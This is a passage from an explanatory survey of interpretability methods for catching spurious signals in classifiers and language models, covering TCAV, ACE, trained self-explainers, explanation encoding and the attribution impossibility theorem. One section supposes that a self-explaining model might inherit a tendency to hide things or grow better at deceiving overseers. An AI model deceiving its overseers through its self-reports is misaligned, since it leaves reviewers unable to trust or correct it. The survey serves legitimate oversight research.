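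The TCAV score is the share of the category's images, $X_k$, for which the result is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

If the output would rise for 83 of 100 pneumonia X-rays, the score is 0.83. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect, and a score near 0 means the concept consistently lowers the output.

The formula counts only the sign of each effect, not its size. A concept that raises the output by a negligible amount in every image scores 1, while one that decides the diagnosis in 60 of 100 images and slightly lowers the output in the other 40 scores 0.60. The score therefore measures how often a concept raises the output, not how much the diagnosis depends on it. Kim and colleagues point out that a user could choose a measure that accounts for size. Unlike the methods in the previous section, TCAV removes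 nothing from the image. It calculates the effect of a very small step, and deleting the tag altogether could have a different effect.

### Ruling out chance

Any set of images produces a CAV, even a random one, and a single random direction can score far from 0.5 because images in the same category tend to have similar gradients. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it doesn't. In one network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras at one layer, but the test eliminated it.

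A small effect can pass the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors from 0.5, so it passes.

The repetition is necessary because single runs are unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, which support opposite conclusions. They prove that the variance of the CAV falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. The variance of the TCAV score doesn't always fall this way. If the concept has no effect on some images, tiny changes in the CAV can make their results positive or negative, and each result counts in full, however small it is. *α-TCAV* (2026) also finds that a more stable CAV need not give a more stable score. Averaging over more runs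 helps, so a user with a fixed supply of random images should split them across several runs.

It is harder to tell whether the direction represents the concept the user had in mind, because a CAV can itself learn a spurious signal. If all the example images of tags came from portable X-ray machines, the CAV might represent "portable machine" and still be perfectly stable from run to run. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that linear concept classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

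To check a CAV, Kim and colleagues suggest sorting other images by how well they match it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, so that CAV probably has a lot to do with suits. Wenkmann and Garreau also list earlier findings that the CAV for a given concept changes with the layer, the example images and the concept's position in the picture. Position matters for hospital tags, since a CAV learned from tags in the centre of the frame may not match tags in the corner.

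### Captioned photographs and an eye disease

To test TCAV where the right answer was known, Kim and colleagues captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a single word each. In one version of the collection, the word always named the category. In others, a random word replaced it in a fixed share of the pictures. They trained four networks on versions with different shares of random words and tested each on photographs without captions. The more a network had learned to rely on the caption instead of the object, the worse it should do on this test.

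Kim and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for two concepts, the object and the caption. For the caption examples, they kept the words and shuffled the other pixels. On cabs, the networks did well without captions regardless of how reliable the training captions had been, and the object had the higher TCAV score. On cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the object's TCAV score. The scores matched what the networks had learned, including the surprising result that the network trained with perfectly reliable captions still relied mainly on the picture to recognize cabs. But the study compared curves for only two categories and four networks, and it did not estimate how often TCAV would miss a fault. Other researchers have since tested TCAV on larger sets of planted faults. Kim and colleagues also showed people heat maps of the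 same networks, and a later section describes the poor results.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a medical network that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors base the grade on specific signs, which served as the concepts. For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use and a low score to one they don't. For level 1, it gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. The network also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight at level 1.

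This is a useful lead, but it doesn't fully explain the error. The score shows that the aneurysms raised the output for level 1, which alone would make the network choose level 1 more often, but the mistake was to choose level 2. The explanation works only if the aneurysms raise the output for level 2 even more, and TCAV scores don't compare the sizes of these effects. Ordinary testing could reveal the mistaken grades, and TCAV added a possible reason for them.

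### When a concept that should not matter gets a high score

If "tag" scores 0.83 and passes the significance test, the reviewer has grounds to suspect the classifier without knowing what else it has learned. The doctors in Kim's example were in the same position when they got a high score for "blue". Kim and colleagues found similar results in two widely used image classifiers. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the category "apron", and a concept for one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender or race. For "dumbbell", the concept "arms" mattered more than the alternatives, and 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show this.

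A high score can also be a false alarm. Suppose most of the reviewer's example images of tags come from patients with pneumonia. The CAV will then point partly towards "pneumonia" as well as "tag", and a step in that direction will raise the pneumonia output of a sound classifier. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrated the problem with a skin-cancer classifier. They added a microscope-lens artefact to some of the images used for checking the classifier. The artefact had not appeared in the training images, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. As they added the artefact to more of the melanoma images, a simple linear probe attributed to it up to 12% of the total importance of the 18 concepts and categories tested. Scores based on CAVs stayed high throughout. In a similar test with a timestamp, the standard CAV score varied between 0.5%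 and 11% from one set of images to the next.

Their own method, ICON, considers all the concepts together and divides the variation in a layer's activations into shares for each concept, the correct category and the remainder. Where two concepts overlap, the stronger one gets the shared part. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation to the artefacts the model had not learned. When Rane and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the microscope artefact was correlated with melanoma, the artefact's share at the output rose as they strengthened the correlation, reaching as much as 43%. The rule for overlaps could still hide a real fault if the spurious signal almost always appears together with a stronger concept. A simpler precaution for users of TCAV is to choose example images of tags equally from healthy and sick patients.

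A large leftover share in ICON also serves as a warning. It means the listed concepts explain little of the layer, so the network may be relying on something missing from the list, or it may represent the listed concepts in a way that a linear method can't detect. TCAV gives no such warning, so a reviewer who tests age, sex and scanner type and gets three low scores learns nothing about the tag.

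### Finding concepts that nobody has suggested

A program could propose the concepts instead. Kim told Quanta Magazine that her group was already writing up a version called "discovery TCAV".

Ghorbani and colleagues built such a method, ACE, and described it in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). ACE cuts the images of one category into segments and runs each segment through a network. It groups segments with similar activations and treats each group as a concept. It then discards segments that don't fit and computes a TCAV score for each remaining group. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses typical settings of 50 images per category, with each image cut three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. This produces about 7,250 segments, which are sorted into ten concepts.

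Almost every picture of a police van contains asphalt, so the asphalt segments form a group. Asphalt is a good candidate for a spurious signal, and nobody had to think of it beforehand. ACE drops grass, which appears in only one picture. In Zech and colleagues' data, the markings of the hospital with most of the pneumonia cases would appear often enough to form a group, but ACE would probably drop a marking found in 2% of the images as an outlier, even if the classifier relied on it completely in those cases. ACE can also find only things that occupy a segment, and many regions of Zech and colleagues' X-rays were each enough to identify the hospital, though they contained no visible object. The ACE paper acknowledges that the results depend on the segmentation, the grouping and, above all, whether the network's activations are a good measure of similarity.

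Later methods changed how the concepts are formed. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) traces the line from ACE through ICE to CRAFT. ICE replaced grouping with a technique that writes each activation as a sum of positive amounts of a few shared parts. People find these parts easier to interpret than groups. CRAFT repeats the technique to break concepts into smaller ones. Sparse autoencoders, a related method, are networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) concedes that they often do worse than simpler methods when the user already knows the concept, but argues that they are powerful for finding unknown concepts, including spurious signals in existing models.

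Someone still has to decide whether a discovered concept is irrelevant, and two papers from 2026 try to automate that decision too. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) flags concepts that a model relies on for a category but that rarely occur with the category in unbiased data. It found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, in agreement with earlier work. The rule requires unbiased data for comparison. If the only images available came from the two hospitals that supplied the training data, the tag would often occur with pneumonia, and the rule would not flag it.

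*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for suspicious concepts using gradients on a separate set of images not labeled for the spurious signal. It then suppresses those concepts in the finished model and measures the result. Two of its tests used Waterbirds, a collection of bird images in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. In both, suppressing the concepts substantially improved accuracy on the group of images where the model did worst, such as water birds on land. This is stronger evidence than a plausible list of concepts, because suppressing a concept with no influence could not have improved accuracy. But both collections are standard benchmarks with a well-known spurious signal, and it's harder to say how many false leads the method would give a reviewer checking a model with unknown faults.

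### Training a language model to predict the effect of a hint

A second network that explains the first in plain English, as Saenko proposed, may produce fluent justifications that don't reflect how the first network works. Li, Guo and colleagues address this problem in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025, revised February 2026) by training explainers on sentences whose accuracy they have measured.

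In one experiment, Li and colleagues use ablation on a target language model that answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. They add a hint to each question, such as "The answer is B", with the letter chosen at random so that the hint is a spurious signal by design. They run the target with and without the hint and record whether its answer changes. The explainer, a second language model, is given the question and the hint and has to predict the outcome in a set form of words. If the target answered B with the hint and C without it, the correct explanation is that the most likely output would change to C. If it answered C both times, the correct explanation is that the output would remain unchanged from C.

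Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\tilde{x}}\Big[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(T(\mathcal{M},x,\tilde{x})\,\big|\,x,\tilde{x}\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the question with the hint, $\tilde{x}$ is the hint, $\mathcal{M}$ is the target and $T(\mathcal{M},x,\tilde{x})$ is the sentence that correctly describes what happened when the hint was removed. The term $p_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the probability that the explainer $\mathcal{E}$ gives to that sentence. If the probability is 0.8, the loss for that question is 0.22, and if it is 0.1, the loss is 2.30. As in Chen and colleagues' concept explainer, the right answers to the exam questions play no part. An explainer gets no credit for a sensible account of why C is correct.

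Li and colleagues worded the hints so that about half of them changed the answer. The table shows the results for the target model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. An exact match requires the explainer to predict both whether the hint changes the answer and what the answer is without the hint. F1 combines missed changes and false alarms into one score, where 100 is best.

| Explainer | Exact match | F1 for "changes or not" | Right answer letter |
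|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, starting from Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Trained, starting from Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 44.4 | 35.3% |

Asking a model about itself is not enough. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time (last row). More surprisingly, Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, did 25 points worse at explaining Qwen3-8B than a copy of Qwen3-8B did, despite having the same training examples (middle row). The gap was smaller when Llama-3.1-8B was the model being explained. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B got 63.8% exact matches, against 56.7% for an explainer that started from Qwen3-8B.

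The same pattern appeared in two other tasks. In one, the explainer predicted what happens when researchers replace some of the target's activations with those from a different prompt. For the target Qwen3-8B, the copy got 64.0% exactly right and Llama-3.1-8B got 54.1%. In the other, explainers described what kinds of text activate a given direction inside Llama-3.1-8B. An automatic judge rated a copy's descriptions 76.2 out of 100, while those from Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger and more capable model, scored 74.1 at best. The difference was larger on a harder version of the task, 49.7 against 33.8 on a different scale. The copy also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training examples, it reached 71% of its final rating, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own final rating.

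Li and colleagues call this privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than other models can. They suggest this is because the explainer's activations resemble the target's. Closely related models do well for the same reason, and sometimes do better than exact copies. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier Llama-3-8B, whose activations are nearly identical, did as well as the copy. On the description task for Google's Gemma-2-9B, the version trained to follow instructions scored 57 and the exact copy scored 43.

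The hint experiment has a simpler possible explanation. A copy of Qwen3-8B has almost the same parameters as the original, so it can work out what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Llama-3.1-8B would often choose a different letter. This would explain why the copy was so much better at naming the letter, even if it didn't inspect the computation behind the answer. The prediction is just as useful either way, but if this explanation is right, the copy's advantage may shrink on tasks that the explainer can't work through the same way.

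### If the best explainer is a copy of the suspect

A reviewer usually wants a second opinion from a source that doesn't make the same errors as the first. These results suggest that an explainer chosen for this independence may be less accurate, since the explainer most likely to be right is the one most similar to the model being checked.

The conflict is mild in the hint experiment. The training labels come from measurements of the target's behaviour, so anyone can check the copy against more measurements, and the 83.4% comes from such a check. The conflict becomes serious when nobody can measure the right answers to the questions the explainer is given. If the target can't distinguish two things, a copy can't at first either, and may not report the confusion. If earlier training gave the target a tendency to hide something, the copy starts with that tendency too, and a few thousand honest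 examples about exam hints may not remove it in other subjects. A different model would be less likely to share these weaknesses but, on this evidence, would make more mistakes of its own. Using both and investigating where they disagree seems a sensible compromise, though it would miss any errors they share.

Access is another difficulty, because copying the target model requires its parameters, which companies often keep secret. An outside auditor would have to use a different model as the explainer or ask the company to build the explainer, which would give the company control over the tool used to audit it.

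Li and colleagues warn that more accurate self-descriptions could lead people to build oversight that depends too much on them, or to trust a model more than they should. A model that understands its own workings better might also be better at deceiving. They conclude that in high-stakes settings such explanations "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques", by which they mean examining the model's internals or running experiments on it.

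Removing a single hint and running the target again is more rigorous than asking an explainer, and it takes about as much computation as asking one of the same size, because the target only has to produce one more short answer. A trained explainer is useful mainly when a prompt has too many parts to remove one by one, or when the reviewer doesn't know which part to suspect. The experiment tests neither case, because every question to the explainer names the hint.

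### Follow-up experiments in 2026

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, studied what happens when the explained model keeps changing. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its own original behaviour, with a penalty that kept its ordinary answers close to the original ones. The answers still drifted somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on hint questions, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals, although all its training examples described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

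This could solve a problem from the previous section, where an explainer trained for one image classifier missed the white circle that a retrained classifier had learned to rely on. When the explainer and target are the same network, the explanations can change along with the behaviour. Guo and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the network by swapping activations between pairs of prompts. Swaps that changed the answer tended to change the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty.

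Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B entirely on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B, which agree with the correct ones for Qwen3-8B in only 53% of cases. Qwen3-8B's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, but the wrong labels reduced their accuracy from 88% to 69%. Each model in the study learned a single kind of task with a known cue, and they leave open whether broader training would have the same effect.

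In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried broader training, and the copy's advantage disappeared. They built an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users' prompts, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour goes away. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 replies. When the system renamed the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one reply of 30. The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

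Karvonen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the two models that Li and colleagues had used. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on 23,944 questions about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other. In both cases, a model's copy did no better than the other model at answering questions about it. They are unsure why their result differs. Privileged access may be fragile, or it may take more data to show up on a broad task. The simpler account of the hint experiment suggests another possible reason, which is that a copy can work out the answer to an exam question internally but can't produce 30 long replies to an edited prompt before answering yes or no.

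Other evidence is also mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers help to predict their behaviour more than explanations from other models do, even stronger ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which models predicted the randomness setting of their own output no better than they predicted that of other models' output. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that an accurate self-report needn't come from observing a decision as it happens. In one study it discusses, researchers trained models to give particular weights to the features of a choice, and the models' reports of those weights correlated with the true ones at about 0.5. The models may have only retrieved a fact about their preferences that the training had stored. The finding that models are best explained by copies of themselves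 holds for Li and colleagues' tasks, but it is too early to rely on it for faults in general.

For screening, it matters more how many cases of undue influence an explainer catches and how many false alarms it raises. Karvonen and colleagues measured both for Qwen3-8B after training it on their broad set of questions, which contained no tests designed around hints. In one test, users described a dispute and gave their own opinion of who was in the wrong. The other used exam questions with hints. Each test had 150 cases in which the opinion or hint had changed the answer and 150 in which it hadn't.

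| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Opinions: caught | Opinions: false alarms | Exam hints: caught | Exam hints: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading the conversation | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |

The untrained model answered yes to almost everything. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the same model had almost never predicted a change, so its untrained answers seem to depend mostly on how the question is asked. Training made it useful on opinions, but it still raised false alarms in half of the harmless exam cases. Opus 4.8, a much more capable model from Anthropic, was better at screening on exam hints, even though it had no special training and no access to Qwen3-8B's internals. A reviewer with access to a strong general model may not need a copy of the model under review.

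Free-form explanations did worse than yes-or-no predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effect of an edit. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Three tools that read activations, including the activation oracles mentioned in the first section, also failed to improve the predictions of Opus 4.8. Such tools have, however, helped auditors find behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, explicitly stated a causal link in 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

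In one of those cases, a user asked Gemma-3-27B what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in its instructions, and changing that default removed the behaviour. The tool's descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one. With these descriptions, the predictor's probability that the default mattered fell from 56% to 32%.

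## What theory says an explanation can establish

A plausible but wrong explanation, like the descriptions that pointed to famous streamers in the xqc case, does little harm if somebody tests it before acting on it. One good experiment can confirm that a classifier relies on the hospital tag, and one such fault is enough to reject a model. But an explanation that reveals no faults is weak evidence that a model is reliable, because no experiment can confirm that the model ignores every irrelevant feature on every possible input.

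### What a flag and a pass are worth

Suppose developers screen 1,000 models, of which 10% are faulty. The screen flags 80% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

A flagged model is faulty with probability 80/260, or 31%. A model that passes is still faulty with probability 20/740, or 2.7%.

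Most flags here are false alarms, so a flag alone doesn't show that a model is faulty. A flag and a pass are equally strong evidence in this example, since a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by four (0.80/0.20) and a pass divides them by four. But a flag is more useful to a reviewer because it comes with a named feature, such as the tag, and the reviewer can test whether the model relies on it. With good tests, checking the 260 flagged models will find all 80 faults among them. A pass gives the reviewer nothing to test, so the reviewer can't tell the 20 faulty models that passed from the other 720.

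The probabilities also depend on how common faults are. If half of all models were faulty, 80% of flags would be correct, and 20% of the models that passed would be faulty. If only 1% of models were faulty, about 4% of flags would be correct.

Even with a perfect explainer, a reviewer who looks at too few inputs can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 2% of images, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. It takes about 150 images to reduce that chance to 5%, and the reviewer has to look at the results for all of them.

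### Hankins's objections

In his 2019 post on Conscious Entities, Peter Hankins raised four objections to relying on explainers like the ones Been Kim was building. The first is that if the explainer is itself a deep network, nobody will understand how it works either, but writing it as an explicit algorithm would seem to require understanding the target network first.

The second half of the dilemma is mistaken. Kernel SHAP is an explicit algorithm whose developers didn't need to understand any particular target, because it only runs the target on altered inputs. The first half is true but less serious than it looks, because a reviewer can check an explainer's claims without knowing how it works, just as customs officers can check a sniffer dog's alert by opening the suitcase. If the explainer gives the tag the highest score, the reviewer can test that score by ablation, which means covering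 the tag, running the target again and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

This check has the usual weaknesses of hiding features. The result depends on what replaces the hidden features, and the check can miss a feature the model relies on if other features carry the same evidence. It also tests only the features that the explainer picked, so it cannot reveal any that the explainer missed.

Hankins's second objection is that an explainer's track record can give only provisional support, because even if it tends to pick out models that later fail, an unexpected failure is always possible. He is right, and the record may also undercount missed faults. Reviewers follow up flags, so they soon learn about false alarms, but they learn about a missed fault only if the model later goes wrong and somebody traces the cause. Planted faults help because the researchers know what the explainer should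 find. If an explainer found 100 out of 100 planted faults, researchers could be 95% confident that its miss rate for faults of that kind was below 3%, but the result would set no limit on its miss rate for other kinds.

The third objection is that a model may use sound rules that its reviewers can't understand. There is some support for this in medicine. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) mention in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* that researchers have used AI to show that electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, can predict new-onset diabetes. A reviewer who rejected every feature without a known medical meaning might well have rejected that model.

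Hankins answers that it would take very bad luck to find a superior model that looked faulty in every case examined. He adds that reviewers can probably trust their judgment when they understand what is going wrong. This applies to the hospital tag, because anyone can see why it would mislead the classifier at another hospital. For a feature that nobody understands, it is safer to test the model on data in which the feature is no longer correlated with the disease. If the model's accuracy collapses, the feature was spurious.

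The last objection is that regulators may mistake explainers for a full solution. Based on the table, a regulator who licensed every model that passed would license 20 faulty ones.

### How an explainer can signal the answer

The reply to the first objection works best when the explainer picks features because the target relies on them, but training can lead the explainer to pick them on some other basis.

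Suppose a target labels photographs as cats or dogs, and an explainer may select only one pixel from each. A second network tries to predict the label from that pixel, and the explainer scores higher the more often the prediction is correct. The colour of one pixel gives almost no information about the animal. But the explainer sees the whole photograph, so it can work out the label and pick a pixel on the left for cats and on the right for dogs. The second network learns this code and predicts every label correctly. With this strategy, which researchers call encoding, the explainer gets a perfect score, but a reviewer learns nothing about what the target relied on.

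L2X is vulnerable because it trains its selector and predictor together, and both improve when they settle on a code in which the choice of features signals the label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, three of whom also developed FastSHAP, showed this with handwritten digits in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). L2X selected a single pixel from each image, and its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. They also proved that such a code can be optimal for the training objective. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as categories, and training penalises each extra feature, then the optimal explainer selects at most one feature. Digit images easily have enough features, with 784 pixels for ten categories. When the input leaves the label uncertain, the choice of features can also signal the probability of each label.

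Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate network that learns to predict labels from randomly selected features, to detect encoding. Each pixel has a 50% chance of being visible in training, whatever the image shows, so the choice of pixels carries no information and EVAL-X can learn only from their values. The table compares the accuracy of each explainer's own predictor with that of EVAL-X on the same selected pixels. INVASE is another explainer that trains its selector and predictor together.

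| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would give about 10%, so L2X's pixels were almost useless without the code. In REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' remedy, the predictor also learns from random selections, so the selector gains nothing by signaling the label through a code like this. FastSHAP's surrogate has the same protection because it too learns from random subsets.

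Jethani and colleagues found a similar gap on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Accuracy on L2X's selections was 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked the explanations for 50 X-rays by whether each showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X almost always came first, with an average rank of 1.08 out of four. The EVAL-X comparison is stronger evidence than the rankings, because radiologists would give a low rank to a correct explanation that pointed to a hospital tag.

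### Features that decide which other features count

Ablation would quickly expose the left-right code, because removing one background pixel doesn't change the target's output, but it can miss subtler encoding. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. Troponin, a substance measured in the blood, indicates heart injury. If the level is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explainer can select the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without selecting troponin, because its predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives. Removing the scan would change the output, so the explanation would pass the ablation check, but the reviewer would still not know that troponin mattered.

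The feature that this kind of explainer leaves out could be the one that makes the model unreliable. A pneumonia classifier might give a cloudy patch in the lung more or less weight depending on the hospital tag, and the explainer could highlight the lung every time and never the tag.

Jethani and colleagues tested for such omissions on three artificial datasets in which one feature determined which of the others mattered. L2X selected the deciding feature in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and INVASE in 38% to 47%. REAL-X always selected it, but irrelevant features made up 3% to 11% of its selections, compared with 1% to 3% of INVASE's.

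Puli and colleagues found a definition that covers both forms of encoding. An explanation encodes if the fact that the explainer selected certain features gives information about the label beyond what their values give. In symbols,

$$P(y \mid x_v,\ E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v)$$

where $y$ is the label, $v$ is a set of features, $x_v$ is their values, and $E_v = 1$ means that the explainer selected exactly that set. To find faults in a model, $y$ should be the target's own output, not the correct label.

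One of their examples uses three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. When $c$ is heads, the label matches $a$ 90% of the time. When $c$ is tails, it matches $b$ 90% of the time. The explainer shows $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second. Someone who knows only the value of $a$ can predict the label 70% of the time, the average of 90% when $c$ is heads and 50% when it is tails. Someone who also knows that the explainer chose to show $a$ can predict it 90% of the time. The extra 20 points come from $c$, which the explanation never shows. Showing $c$ together with the relevant flip would make all of this information explicit.

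EVAL-X doesn't fully solve this problem. An explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score can't be encoding, but no explanation can reach that score if the explainer may select only one flip. The encoding explanation then scores better than one that always shows $c$. REAL-X trains on much the same score and has the same weakness. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one selection, its explanations matched the encoding pattern on at least 80% of simulated inputs. They also matched the pattern every time on pictures in which a colour determined which of two animal photographs set the label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that EVAL-X could also fail to detect deliberately encoded explanations of film reviews that were 10 to 100 words long.

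Another check, ROAR, which Kim helped develop, removes the selected features and retrains a model on the rest. If the retrained model does badly, the features must have mattered. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR can give an encoding explanation its top score. *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes a related problem in which the retrained model can learn to infer the label from the positions of the removed features.

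Puli and colleagues' own check, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score for the information that the choice of features carries. With a large enough penalty, every explanation that doesn't encode ranks above every one that does. STRIPE-X is therefore good for detecting encoding but questionable for choosing an explainer. An explainer that selects the same pixel in every image encodes nothing, so it would rank above one that finds all the right features except one.

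Encoding also occurs in explanations written by language models. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 whether the writer of a short review liked a film, and told it to list all the words it had relied on. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, and some ended by telling the reader to reverse the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the correct adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Explainers don't need training to encode. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) found encoding in attributions from standard methods, including Kernel SHAP, on artificial logic problems, mostly the more complicated ones.

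### The impossibility theorem

Better training can reduce encoding. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques, Kim and colleagues found a limit that applies even to exact scores.

The theory concerns a reviewer who wants to know how a model's output responds to small changes in one feature, such as whether the probability of pneumonia changes when the hospital tag gets slightly brighter. The reviewer has to decide from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the probability that the reviewer detects a real response, and specificity is the probability that the reviewer correctly reports that there is none. Both refer to the worst case among all the models the reviewer might be facing. Guessing always gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1. For example, flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always reporting a response gives a sensitivity of 1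 and a specificity of 0.

The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete, as Shapley values are, so its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, such as the training data.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would have got alone.
- The baseline includes values outside the small range that the reviewer is asking about.
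- The possible models are flexible enough to behave in one way inside that range and follow a few straight-line pieces outside it.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if an attribution method is complete and linear, and the class of models is flexible enough, then any test that infers a model's behavior from the attributions has sensitivity and specificity that add up to at most 1. No such test is therefore guaranteed to beat guessing. The result applies to ordinary neural networks explained with SHAP or with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

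A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the brightness of the tag, from 0 to 1. The image has a brightness of 0.5, the reviewer asks about the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and the baseline covers all values from 0 to 1 evenly. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the model's output at 0.5 minus its average output over the baseline.

| Model | Output | Between 0.4 and 0.6 | Average output | Attribution |
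|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 0.5 | Flat | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | Equal to the brightness | Rising | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 between 0.4 and 0.6, falling in straight lines to 0 at both ends | Flat | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Models A and B get the same attribution, although only B responds to the tag. Models A and C get different attributions, although they behave identically throughout the range the reviewer cares about. This is possible because the attribution depends partly on how the model behaves far from the image, which can vary freely without affecting the output nearby. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution, there is a model with both. The argument extends to models with many features because linearity gives the tag the same score it would get alone. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a model is insensitive to a feature, and a positive score doesn't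 show that increasing the feature would increase the output.

The worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one family of very simple curves, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction for at least a quarter of the models. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method was much better than guessing on the images.

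The image tests are less relevant to screening than they may seem. They checked whether the output was unusually sensitive to one pixel when its value changed by up to 10% of its range. A reviewer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag wants to know how the output changes when the whole tag is removed.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that reviewers define the question precisely and then answer it by running the model on altered inputs. They calculate how many runs this takes if the output can change only at a limited rate. For one feature, $n$ runs at randomly chosen values give no false alarms and a sensitivity of

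$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that matters, $\delta$ is how far the feature may move, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change. Suppose the reviewer wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when a pixel moves by up to 0.05, and $L$ is 1. Five runs then give a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. Testing every way of altering a larger tag would be impractical, but checking whether covering the whole tag changes the output takes only one extra run per image.

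Someone must first suspect the tag, and attributions can still help with that. *XAudit* (2022) reports that, in experiments, explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries needed to audit a model, although its worst-case results are pessimistic.

### How far the theorem reaches

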